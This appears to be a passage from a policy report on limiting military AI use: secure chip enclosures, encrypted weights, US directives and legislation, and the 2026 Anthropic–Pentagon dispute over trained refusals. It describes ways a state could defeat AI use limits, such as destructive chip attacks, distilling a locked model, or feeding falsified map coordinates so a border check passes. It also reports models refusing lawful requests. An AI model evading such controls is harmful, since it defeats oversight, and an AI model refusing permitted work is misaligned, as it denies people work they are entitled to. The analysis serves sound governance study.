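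Strong enclosures exist for smaller devices that store secret keys, such as those used in banking. Petrie and Aarne found four on sale with the top rating under the US standard, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken these four, though researchers broke an older IBM model. Engineers would have to adapt such enclosures to the size and heat of an AI chip.

Other parts are at the prototype stage. One FlexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use, which could help show what kind of work the chip is doing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes DistilLock, which runs a company's model in a protected area on a customer's device. The customer can train a smaller model on the company model's answers without seeing that model's weights.

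Nobody has built the complete FlexHEG system, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules". Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but they estimated that chips with the system built in would displace older ones in leading AI work 3.7 to 7.9 years after a chip maker started on the design. Adding parts to existing machines might take two to four years if it went smoothly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a simpler device, also not yet built, called a secure weight module. It would store the model's weights and do all the computing inside a sealed boundary, and it would accept only a few kinds of request.

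The main American bill in this area, the Chip Security Act, regulates where chips go rather than what they run. The version introduced in 2025 would have required advanced chips to have location verification before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but reports differ on what the approved version requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cites a statement from a House committee that supports the bill, saying that it mandates location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill doesn't force companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off, and that the commerce secretary may waive parts of it.

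In early December 2026 congressional leaders cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defense legislation, which had not yet passed (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, link the push for stricter controls to criticism from both parties of how the administration had policed chip sales to China. The bill would help the US government trace chips abroad, but it wouldn't restrict what the Pentagon does with its own. Petrie and colleagues had expected a January 2025 export rule to create demand for more secure chips, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule.

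### When the state is the attacker

A state that owns a server has the time and the laboratory to attack it, whereas a thief who steals one has little time and probably no laboratory. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) explains that current confidential-computing protections were not designed to resist advanced attackers with physical access, and that researchers found in 2025 that such access can defeat them. Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat even the best enclosures now available, but they say they can't estimate the cost per device.

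Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. A large country's defence ministry could gather those resources, and it would already have physical access to the hardware.

The state also needs to succeed only once, because it could then run the extracted weights on any number of computers. Suppose each attempt on a chip has a 1 percent chance of extracting the weights and otherwise destroys the chip. A state that tries this on 300 chips has about a 95 percent chance of at least one success. At $40,000 each, 300 chips would cost $12 million.

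Regular checks might expose such an effort. Petrie and Aarne suggest having chips report frequently that they are intact, and having investigators look into any that stop. The ministry would find it hard to explain losing 300 chips in peacetime, but in a war it could say the enemy had destroyed them, and inspectors could hardly visit the front to check.

A state that can command the manufacturer might not need to attack the chip. The key service accepts a chip because the manufacturer vouches for its secret key. A government could order the manufacturer to vouch for a key that belonged to no real chip, and then obtain the model's key on a computer that didn't enforce the limits. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that someone who can alter a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection. Intel and Nvidia are American companies, so the hardware would restrain a foreign army that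 bought their chips more reliably than it would restrain the US government.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to make chips could gradually leave an international agreement by making them without guarantee processors. These chips couldn't decrypt encrypted weights, but they could run any model whose weights the state had in readable form. Encrypting the weights later would not remove any readable copy the ministry had from training the model itself or from an earlier unencrypted delivery by the vendor. A government could also seize the vendor's copy or start with an open-weight model.

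Even if the chip protects the weights perfectly, a ministry can train a second model on the locked model's answers, as DistilLock's customers do with permission. The ministry could collect strike plans for foreign cities and use them to train a model without the lock. The second model would probably be less capable, but it could plan strikes at home as well as abroad.

The chip also can't detect how people use its answers. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for security flaws, which runs the same way on the hardware whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them. In the strike-planning system, an officer could give the model a map on which the capital's streets had foreign coordinates, then convert the coordinates in the finished plan back to the real ones. The border check would run as approved and detect no violation.

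Petrie and colleagues see a further problem with drones and other weapons, because someone could swap out the chip during a conflict. They consider it very difficult to prevent this or to prove to others that it can't happen.

Most of these routes take preparation, so the hardware, like a trained refusal, would hinder a sudden coup more than one a ministry had planned for a year.

### Leaving the model on the vendor's servers

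The simplest way to keep a state from taking a chip apart is for the vendor to keep the chip and run the model in its own data centre. The state then sends requests and receives answers, as the Pentagon does under OpenAI's cloud-only agreement.

Thiergart and colleagues would add a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. If the connection were capped at 10 kilobytes a second, or about three pages of text, an intruder who had defeated every other protection would still need more than six years to copy a two-terabyte model.

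| Arrangement | Who can change the limits alone | When the army needs outside contact |
|---|---|---|
| Readable weights on the state's computers | The state | Never |
| Encrypted weights on the state's computers | Nobody, if the signers are independent and the hardware holds | At each restart or licence renewal |
| Vendor's servers | The vendor | For every request |

Hosting makes the vendor a single point of control, and a hacker or dishonest employee with enough access could change the limits too. The vendor is also subject to some state's laws. If its data centre is in the customer's country, soldiers can surround the building, though they would need the staff's help or the passwords to use the model.

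An army may also not want a company to see its plans. Confidential computing can help by hiding the army's data from whoever runs the servers. The army would first have to use attestation to check that the vendor was running software that kept no copies.

The greatest weakness of hosting is its dependence on communications. If jamming cut the link for two hours a day, an army planning 1,000 strikes a day would have about 80 plans waiting. A headquarters might tolerate that, but a drone whose model was on a distant server would stop responding as soon as it lost the signal. Encrypted weights on local computers need much less contact, since an officer can carry a licence to a cut-off base once every three months.

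A state could reduce both risks by putting the servers in a building that neither it nor the vendor can enter alone. Petrie and colleagues expect early systems to rely on locks, seals and cameras, and Petrie and Aarne point out that a whole data centre can serve as the secure enclosure. Guards from the court and the ministry could share custody, much as American custodians kept hold of bombs on allied bases. Soldiers could still storm the building, but the computers could erase their keys before anyone reached the machines.

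Joint custody isn't possible for a drone, because it has to carry its model to fly through jamming. An enemy is also more likely to capture a drone's computer than any other, so encrypting the model's weights is worthwhile even if the drone's owner could get around the protection.

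## Laws and directives on who may change the limits

A drone that carries its own model can't stay in joint custody, but the officers who buy, program and launch it are subject to law. A law can therefore protect a limit even on a machine that has no lock. But people can change laws too, and one person can change some legal rules with a signature.

### How many people it takes

| Rule in the United States | Who can loosen it | What slows the change |
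|---|---|---|
| Order or internal memo | The official who issued it, or a superior | Nothing |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | Nothing |
| Department directive | The defense secretary or deputy secretary | Drafting and internal consultation |
| Treaty | Usually the president, by withdrawing | A notice period, often six months |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each house | Committees, votes and a possible veto |

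A treaty ranks below a statute here because it is much easier to leave than to make. To join one, the president needs two-thirds of the Senate and at least one willing foreign government. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice and left the treaty that limited missile defences, without a vote in Congress. A treaty can make leaving harder. Under the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, a state at war when its notice period runs out remains bound until the war ends. Governments have no comparable treaty on autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says they have not agreed on a definition of such weapons.

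A presidential memorandum is far weaker, because a president can cancel it with a signature. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, cancelled President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance that went with it. That guidance had barred agencies from taking humans out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Other policies may still contain the same ban.

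Trump's memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor could then not loosen or tighten a limit by itself. The memorandum also seems to rule out giving a vendor a veto over changes, or letting it issue the licences that keep a chip running, if the vendor could use either power to stop the system. Because this clause applies only to companies, it would not prevent a court or a legislative committee from holding a key.

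### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the U.S. Department of Defense's main rule on weapons that choose their own targets. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

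The directive bans neither kind. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. They check the design, the testing, the legal review and whether the weapon will stay within the area its commander intends.

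Four groups of weapons don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised systems that protect bases or crewed vehicles by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles, when an attack is too fast or too large for people to handle
- supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some jammers

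The directive also leaves out mines, cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. If an army under this directive used the strike-planning system, the three officials would probably never review it, because officers approve every target, so the weapons would count as semi-autonomous, and the planning software might not count as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as one weapon system would require a new definition.

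Classification also depends on the department's intent. A weapon whose hardware could work autonomously avoids the review if the department does not intend it to work that way in any mode. Just Security warns that different groups define autonomous weapons differently and routinely confuse the categories.

### When the software or the battlefield changes

Suppose the army connects the planner to armed drones and lets them pick their own targets anywhere the limits file allows. That makes the system autonomous, and the three officials approve it for use abroad. Then enemy troops seize the strip inside the border, and the army wants to install version 42.

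Under the directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers them. Home soil would probably count as a new environment, though an officer could argue that the terrain is much the same on both sides of the border. The service that owns the weapon has to submit it for review, so it makes the first judgment about whether the change is big enough. It can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice.

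Smaller changes need new tests but no new approval. After a weapon's initial operational testing, engineers must check that no software change has weakened "critical safety features". The service must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing. An army that retrained the drones' model would have to test it again, but it is unclear under the directive whether a refusal to attack a domestic city is a critical safety feature.

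The directive is mainly about making weapons do what their commanders want. It defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". If a commander deliberately struck the capital, that might be a crime, but it would hardly be an unintended engagement. The required protection against tampering is likewise aimed at "unauthorized parties", which do not include the army's own programmers.

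Testers must confirm that a weapon's AI algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". The requirement is sensible, because engineers need to be able to fix a drone that keeps mistaking ambulances for trucks. But it also discourages designers from adding a lock that would slow the owner's changes.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials who conduct it. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not define urgent need. A waiver leaves the rules on testing and human judgment in place, but it lets one person make a decision that otherwise requires approval from three. The president can already dismiss all three reviewers at will.

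### Rewriting and neglecting the rules

The department can change the directive without outside consent. Trump's memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, the first fixed schedule the directive has had, according to CSIS. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, argued for frequent revision in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying new inventions could make a policy outdated in six months.

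Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth on June 12 about the risks of a rapid rewrite. Gallego asked how the department would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. About a week later, he told NOTUS he had received no reply.

The deadline for the new version passed in early September, and by early December none had appeared in press reports. The department may have issued one quietly, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. That doctrine, which Bloomberg saw, describes an expected move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine isn't classified, but the latest version available to the public dates from 2018. A Pentagon official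 said in response that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

A looser directive might also loosen OpenAI's contract, through its undated clause on human control.

The Department of Homeland Security is a plainer example of a department loosening its own rules. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department revised its AI directive so that its chief AI officer can waive any requirement, "including prohibited uses of AI". The officer must consult colleagues, record the reasons and stay within the law and governmentwide policy, but because one official can waive the prohibitions, they work more like defaults.

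Officials can also weaken a rule by neglecting it. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six principles for responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported on a survey of ten officials building ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, but four officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, so the gaps are unlikely to close soon.

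The Pentagon's testing office has a similar problem. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A rule that every software change must be tested is much less effective if hardly anyone is available to do the tests.

### What Congress has added

Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon to report what it does. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* reproduces a provision requiring the defense secretary to tell the congressional defense committees about any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or its successor. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver is likely to last. The secretary may put part of the notice in a classified annex.

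The notice is due within 30 days after the waiver, so it can't prevent the waiver. If the deputy secretary waived the review for a 30-day operation in the occupied strip, Congress might first hear of it on the last day. The provision also covers only waivers, so it would not require notice if the department rewrote the directive so that the weapon no longer needed a review.

The same section adds legal reviews to the fiscal 2025 act's required report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Committee members can ask questions about the report, but it doesn't give them a vote.

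The draft of the fiscal 2027 act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10, 2026, goes much further. According to Liang, it would write the existing review process into law and require supervision by human operators, a way to stop the weapon, and records of how it chose its targets. It would also forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same subjects when it updates its directive, but would give it far more discretion.

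| Provision | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a loosening of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of waivers | Law | Reveals it, up to 30 days later |
| Reports on lethal autonomous weapons, including legal reviews | Law | Reveals it |
| Senate text: senior review written into law | Pending | Would block the department from abolishing the review, and delay new weapons |
| Senate text: no AI in nuclear launch decisions | Pending | Would block it |
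| Senate text: record of failures and near misses | Pending | Would reveal some of the results |
| House text: instructions for updating the directive | Pending | Would leave the decision to the department |

Even the Senate text would leave much for the department to interpret. NOTUS observes that the text doesn't spell out what human judgment would look like. One clause also requires weapons to comply with "Department of Defense policy", which the department could keep rewriting. If the final law kept the deputy secretary's waiver, that one official could still set the review aside.

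Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in mid-November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version. The Democrats had just won both houses. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January. His bill with Chris Coons was the main basis for the Senate text, and as chair he would be well placed to revive that text if it fails this year.

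However, the president could veto it. By November 12 the Democrats and their allies had won at least 255 House seats and 55 Senate seats. If everyone voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need roughly 35 House Republicans and 12 Senate Republicans. They could get those votes for an annual defense act, which also contains much that Republicans want. Congress overrode Trump's veto of one in January 2021.

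Congress could also turn its notice rule into a delay. American law requires the president to notify Congress of large arms sales and then wait, usually 30 days, so that members have time to vote against them. A waiver of the weapons review could work the same way. Such a rule would need an exception for emergencies, and the president would probably decide what counted as an emergency. In 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency to skip the waiting period for about $8 billion of arms sales, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

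A president can often act under existing powers. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone forces together by October 2027. The officials planning it wrote on November 30 that if Congress did not legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Vincent writes that such a command must be authorized by statute, but the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president may create it under an existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would still have to confirm its commander, and the budget powers that Hegseth wants may need new legislation. Congress has more power when the executive needs its approval for money or an appointment than when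 the executive only has to notify it.

### Is the threat of punishment enough?

A Defense Department official told NOTUS that responsibility for using AI lawfully lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". On this view, a lock is unnecessary because an officer who breaks the law can face a court-martial. Law also covers old weapons that have no lock, and a judge can deal with a case that no programmer foresaw, such as enemy troops in a border town. Horowitz isn't very worried about the rewrite of the directive, because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. He is probably right about that, since a drone that attacks the wrong target endangers its own side. But someone can still deliberately use a perfectly reliable drone against the wrong people, and Horowitz would like Congress to write the requirement for human decisions about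 the use of force into law.

Punishment also requires a clear breach, and the executive has considerable control over what counts as one. The same official claimed that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been "in the loop", but the directive allows weapons that attack without further human input once the senior officials approve them. The official's description adds a safeguard that the text lacks, and the department could drop it just as easily by describing the directive differently.

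The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, the law closest to the border rule, has a similar weakness. It generally forbids using federal troops to enforce the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. The Insurrection Act is one such exception, and the president decides when to invoke it.

Secrecy makes breaches harder to find. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. There is good reason for this, since an enemy could learn from a published review how to deceive the weapon. Members of the defense committees can read classified notices, but a citizen who doesn't know that a waiver exists can't challenge it in court. Trump's memorandum was also to have a classified annex, and the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

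Even a proven crime may go unpunished, because the president can pardon federal offences, including those tried by court-martial. In November 2019 Trump pardoned two Army officers, one convicted of murder in Afghanistan and the other awaiting trial for it. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents immunity from prosecution for acts within their core constitutional powers. The threat of prosecution is therefore a serious restraint on a colonel who acts alone, but a much weaker one on a president or on officers who expect the president to protect them.

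A law would protect the limits better if it changed who holds the signing keys. Congress could forbid the Pentagon to buy a strike-planning system unless the system rejected any limits file that a court had not signed. The president could veto that act, or challenge it in court as an intrusion on the command of the armed forces. But once the act was in force, the defense secretary could not remove the court's key by rewriting a directive. The secretary would have to persuade Congress to repeal the act, or order engineers to build a system that was plainly illegal.

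## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute over who controls a deployed model

No American statute requires the Pentagon to get an outsider's consent before it loosens the limits on an AI system. In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep such a veto by contract. It insisted on two limits for a model the armed forces were already using, and the government blacklisted the company. The lawsuits that followed produced an unusually detailed record of what each side could change on its own.

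### From a strategy memo to a blacklist

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out this history, most of which neither side disputed. The usage policy for these models allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat the bans as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

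That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth made the demand general policy. In his AI strategy memo, which called for models free of usage constraints, he told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

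Between December and early March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government didn't contest, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude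 without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president make companies give priority to defense orders.

The act might have been enough to remove the two bans, since they existed only in the terms of use. Removing a trained refusal would have meant ordering Anthropic's engineers to train a different model. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so the courts in these cases didn't have to decide whether the act authorizes such an order.

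Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized such a boycott. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

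### What each side could change

Michael made the written case for the designation in a four-page memo dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation.

Anthropic replied with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public-sector work. They described the arrangement as follows:

- Anthropic delivers the model to the department or to a main contractor. After that it can't alter the model, shut it down or see what users ask it.
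- The deployed model is static, which means that its weights don't change while people use it.
- Anthropic can't patch the model like ordinary software. It has to train a new one to replace the old.
- The department and the cloud providers test each new model before it enters service, partly with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests.
- Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

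These statements come from one party to a lawsuit, but the government offered no evidence against them, though it had a strong incentive to do so. Instead, it told the court that real-time access to the model was not its "true concern" and that it feared what Anthropic might put into a future version.

Anthropic and the department in effect share control over changes to the model, much like a 2-of-2 approval rule. Anthropic has to train each new version, and the department can decline to install it. The cloud provider's tests add a further check. Anthropic could not have made a model already in service refuse more requests.

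Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two bans. If an analyst had asked Claude to search millions of Americans' phone records, the model might have refused, depending on its training, but Anthropic would not have known about the request. The company also could not stop the department from replacing Claude.

It is less clear whether the Pentagon could have altered Claude by itself, and the California ruling didn't depend on it. The department's suppliers ran computers that held copies of the weights, so the government could have obtained them much more easily than a thief could. But customers of a hosted model don't usually get a readable copy or permission to retrain it. If the government had ordered a cloud company to hand over the weights, it could probably have trained the refusals away. It would then have faced another lawsuit and received no further versions from Anthropic,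 so buying from a competitor was easier.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders have to know whether their software will carry out a lawful task. An officer can't reason with a model that refuses halfway through an operation, and people may die because of the delay. A vendor that has set two limits may also add a third. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

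Testing reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. Suppose a new version would refuse one lawful request in 10,000, of a kind nobody thought to test for specifically. A test of 3,000 randomly chosen requests would miss the problem about 74 percent of the time. An army making 1,000 requests a day would get such a refusal about once every ten days.

Michael also said Anthropic's leaders told him on December 4, 2025, that the department could get an exception to one of the bans, but would have to call the company at the time and ask. He objected to this as a demand for an "approval role" in the chain of command, though Anthropic may have meant it as a concession. Any second key-holder has a similar role. If the vendor held a key to the limits file, the ministry would have to phone it before opening the occupied strip to strikes, and the army might have to wait for an answer while enemy troops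 dug in.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its product.

Anthropic answers that it never asked to run operations. Amodei wrote in February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. A manufacturer often knows best where its product fails, and Anthropic said its own testing showed that Claude wasn't ready for autonomous warfare. It stated its limits openly and was willing to lose the work, and the department could have bought another model.

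That argument is strongest for autonomous weapons, where the company's engineers know things that the customer doesn't. The ban on mass surveillance rests more on a political judgment that current law permits too much. Anthropic has no special authority to make that judgment for the country. But "all lawful uses" leaves much of that judgment to the executive, which has a large say in what counts as lawful.

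### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin decided the first case on August 27, mostly in Anthropic's favour. It concerned a procurement law that lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier if "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a sensitive system. Lin read the law as aimed at covert acts and hacking, not at contract terms that a supplier announces and defends in public.

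By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Many suppliers could hide something in an update. The government said Anthropic was different because the department no longer trusted it. Lin found that this distrust rested mainly on the company's public criticism. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond before the penalties took effect.

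Lin thought it inconsistent to call a company a threat days after proposing to compel its services as essential. The two positions can be more compatible than she allowed, since a department may fear a supplier because it depends on that supplier. But Michael's memo raised the possibility of sabotage, and a government that expected sabotage would be unlikely to want to force the company to keep supplying it.

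The department also skipped a safeguard in its own regulations, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence before a designation. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The rule brings in a second official with no stake in the negotiation, for much the same reason that the Air Force wants a second technician beside a warhead.

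Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her rulings also left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another vendor by lawful means. Anthropic won protection for its speech and its other business, but even a complete victory would not have kept the two limits in force.

### Can training alone make a vendor a risk?

The second designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged the designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.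 On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The act covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it, as Mondaq explains. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that definition, motive doesn't matter. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it controls how the product works. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called such manipulation a "certainty", though he had no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions".

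The majority said the department could reasonably fear that this control would interfere with its work. Military Times reported that it raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and might supply updates. Anthropic therefore could not rely on the model being static and having no remote switch, because it had already shaped the model.

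The two courts also interpreted the same incidents differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the majority pointed to an agency where Claude had turned down questions from researchers, and to a statement by Anthropic that its terms would not allow a possible military operation. Lin had given both kinds of incident little weight. In her account, Claude refused questions from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. An unnamed Anthropic executive had raised a question with a contractor about a military operation, but the record didn't show what the concern was, and Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection. RedState identifies the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's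 leader, Nicolás Maduro.

The difference is partly legal. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It also excused the department's failure to give Anthropic the required advance notice, reasoning that notice would not have changed the decision.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), and that this act, like the one in the California case, requires malicious intent. The wording gives her some support. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage, and a reader would normally expect the last item to resemble the others.

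The majority is right about the technology. A refusal trained into the weights can stop a commander as surely as a remote switch can, and the company that trains it in controls part of what the model will do. People who want limits that bind the state can hardly deny that those limits would sometimes get in its way. But the majority's reading is so broad that it could apply to any developer, since every developer trains its model, and all 31 public models that EdgeRunner tested refused some of the veterans' questions. The department would still have to show a reasonable national-security concern and explain why milder measures wouldn't be enough, though that may not be difficult after this ruling.

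The opinion also lets the department judge which refusals are a problem. The Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the department reasonably feared losing functions it "deems contractually authorized and necessary". If a vendor trained the strike-planning model never to plan an attack on the capital, and the ministry's lawyers considered such an attack lawful, the same reasoning might let the ministry exclude the vendor over that refusal.

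### The rehearing petition

On October 13 Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full court, to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". A week later 17 former national-security officials, who had served under presidents of both parties, filed a brief in support. They wrote that no company can promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported.

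The government opposed the petition on November 18, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Eight days earlier, a think tank aligned with Trump had supported the department in a brief that cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case. The court had not yet decided whether to do so when Morse wrote on November 20. Since 2018 the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases, but three cases are weak evidence, and full appeals courts grant few requests to take a case.

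In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its contracts. By mid-October it had not published the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly, according to Steptoe, but some contractors had already received instructions to remove Anthropic's products. A contractor can generally still use Claude for work unrelated to its defense contracts.

### What the other vendors accepted

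Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. In mid-2025 the department had given OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's, and GenAI.mil opened that December with Google's Gemini. OpenAI accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work on the day Trump banned Anthropic. By OpenAI's own description, though, it kept more technical control over its deployed model than Anthropic ever had:

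| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Partner platforms, with no access for Anthropic after delivery | Cloud only |
| Runtime filter | A monitor that can't block anything | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Who may change the safeguards | Anthropic trains a new model; the department and cloud provider must approve it | OpenAI, at its "full discretion" |
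| Limits on use | Flat bans on two uses | All lawful uses, with wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons |
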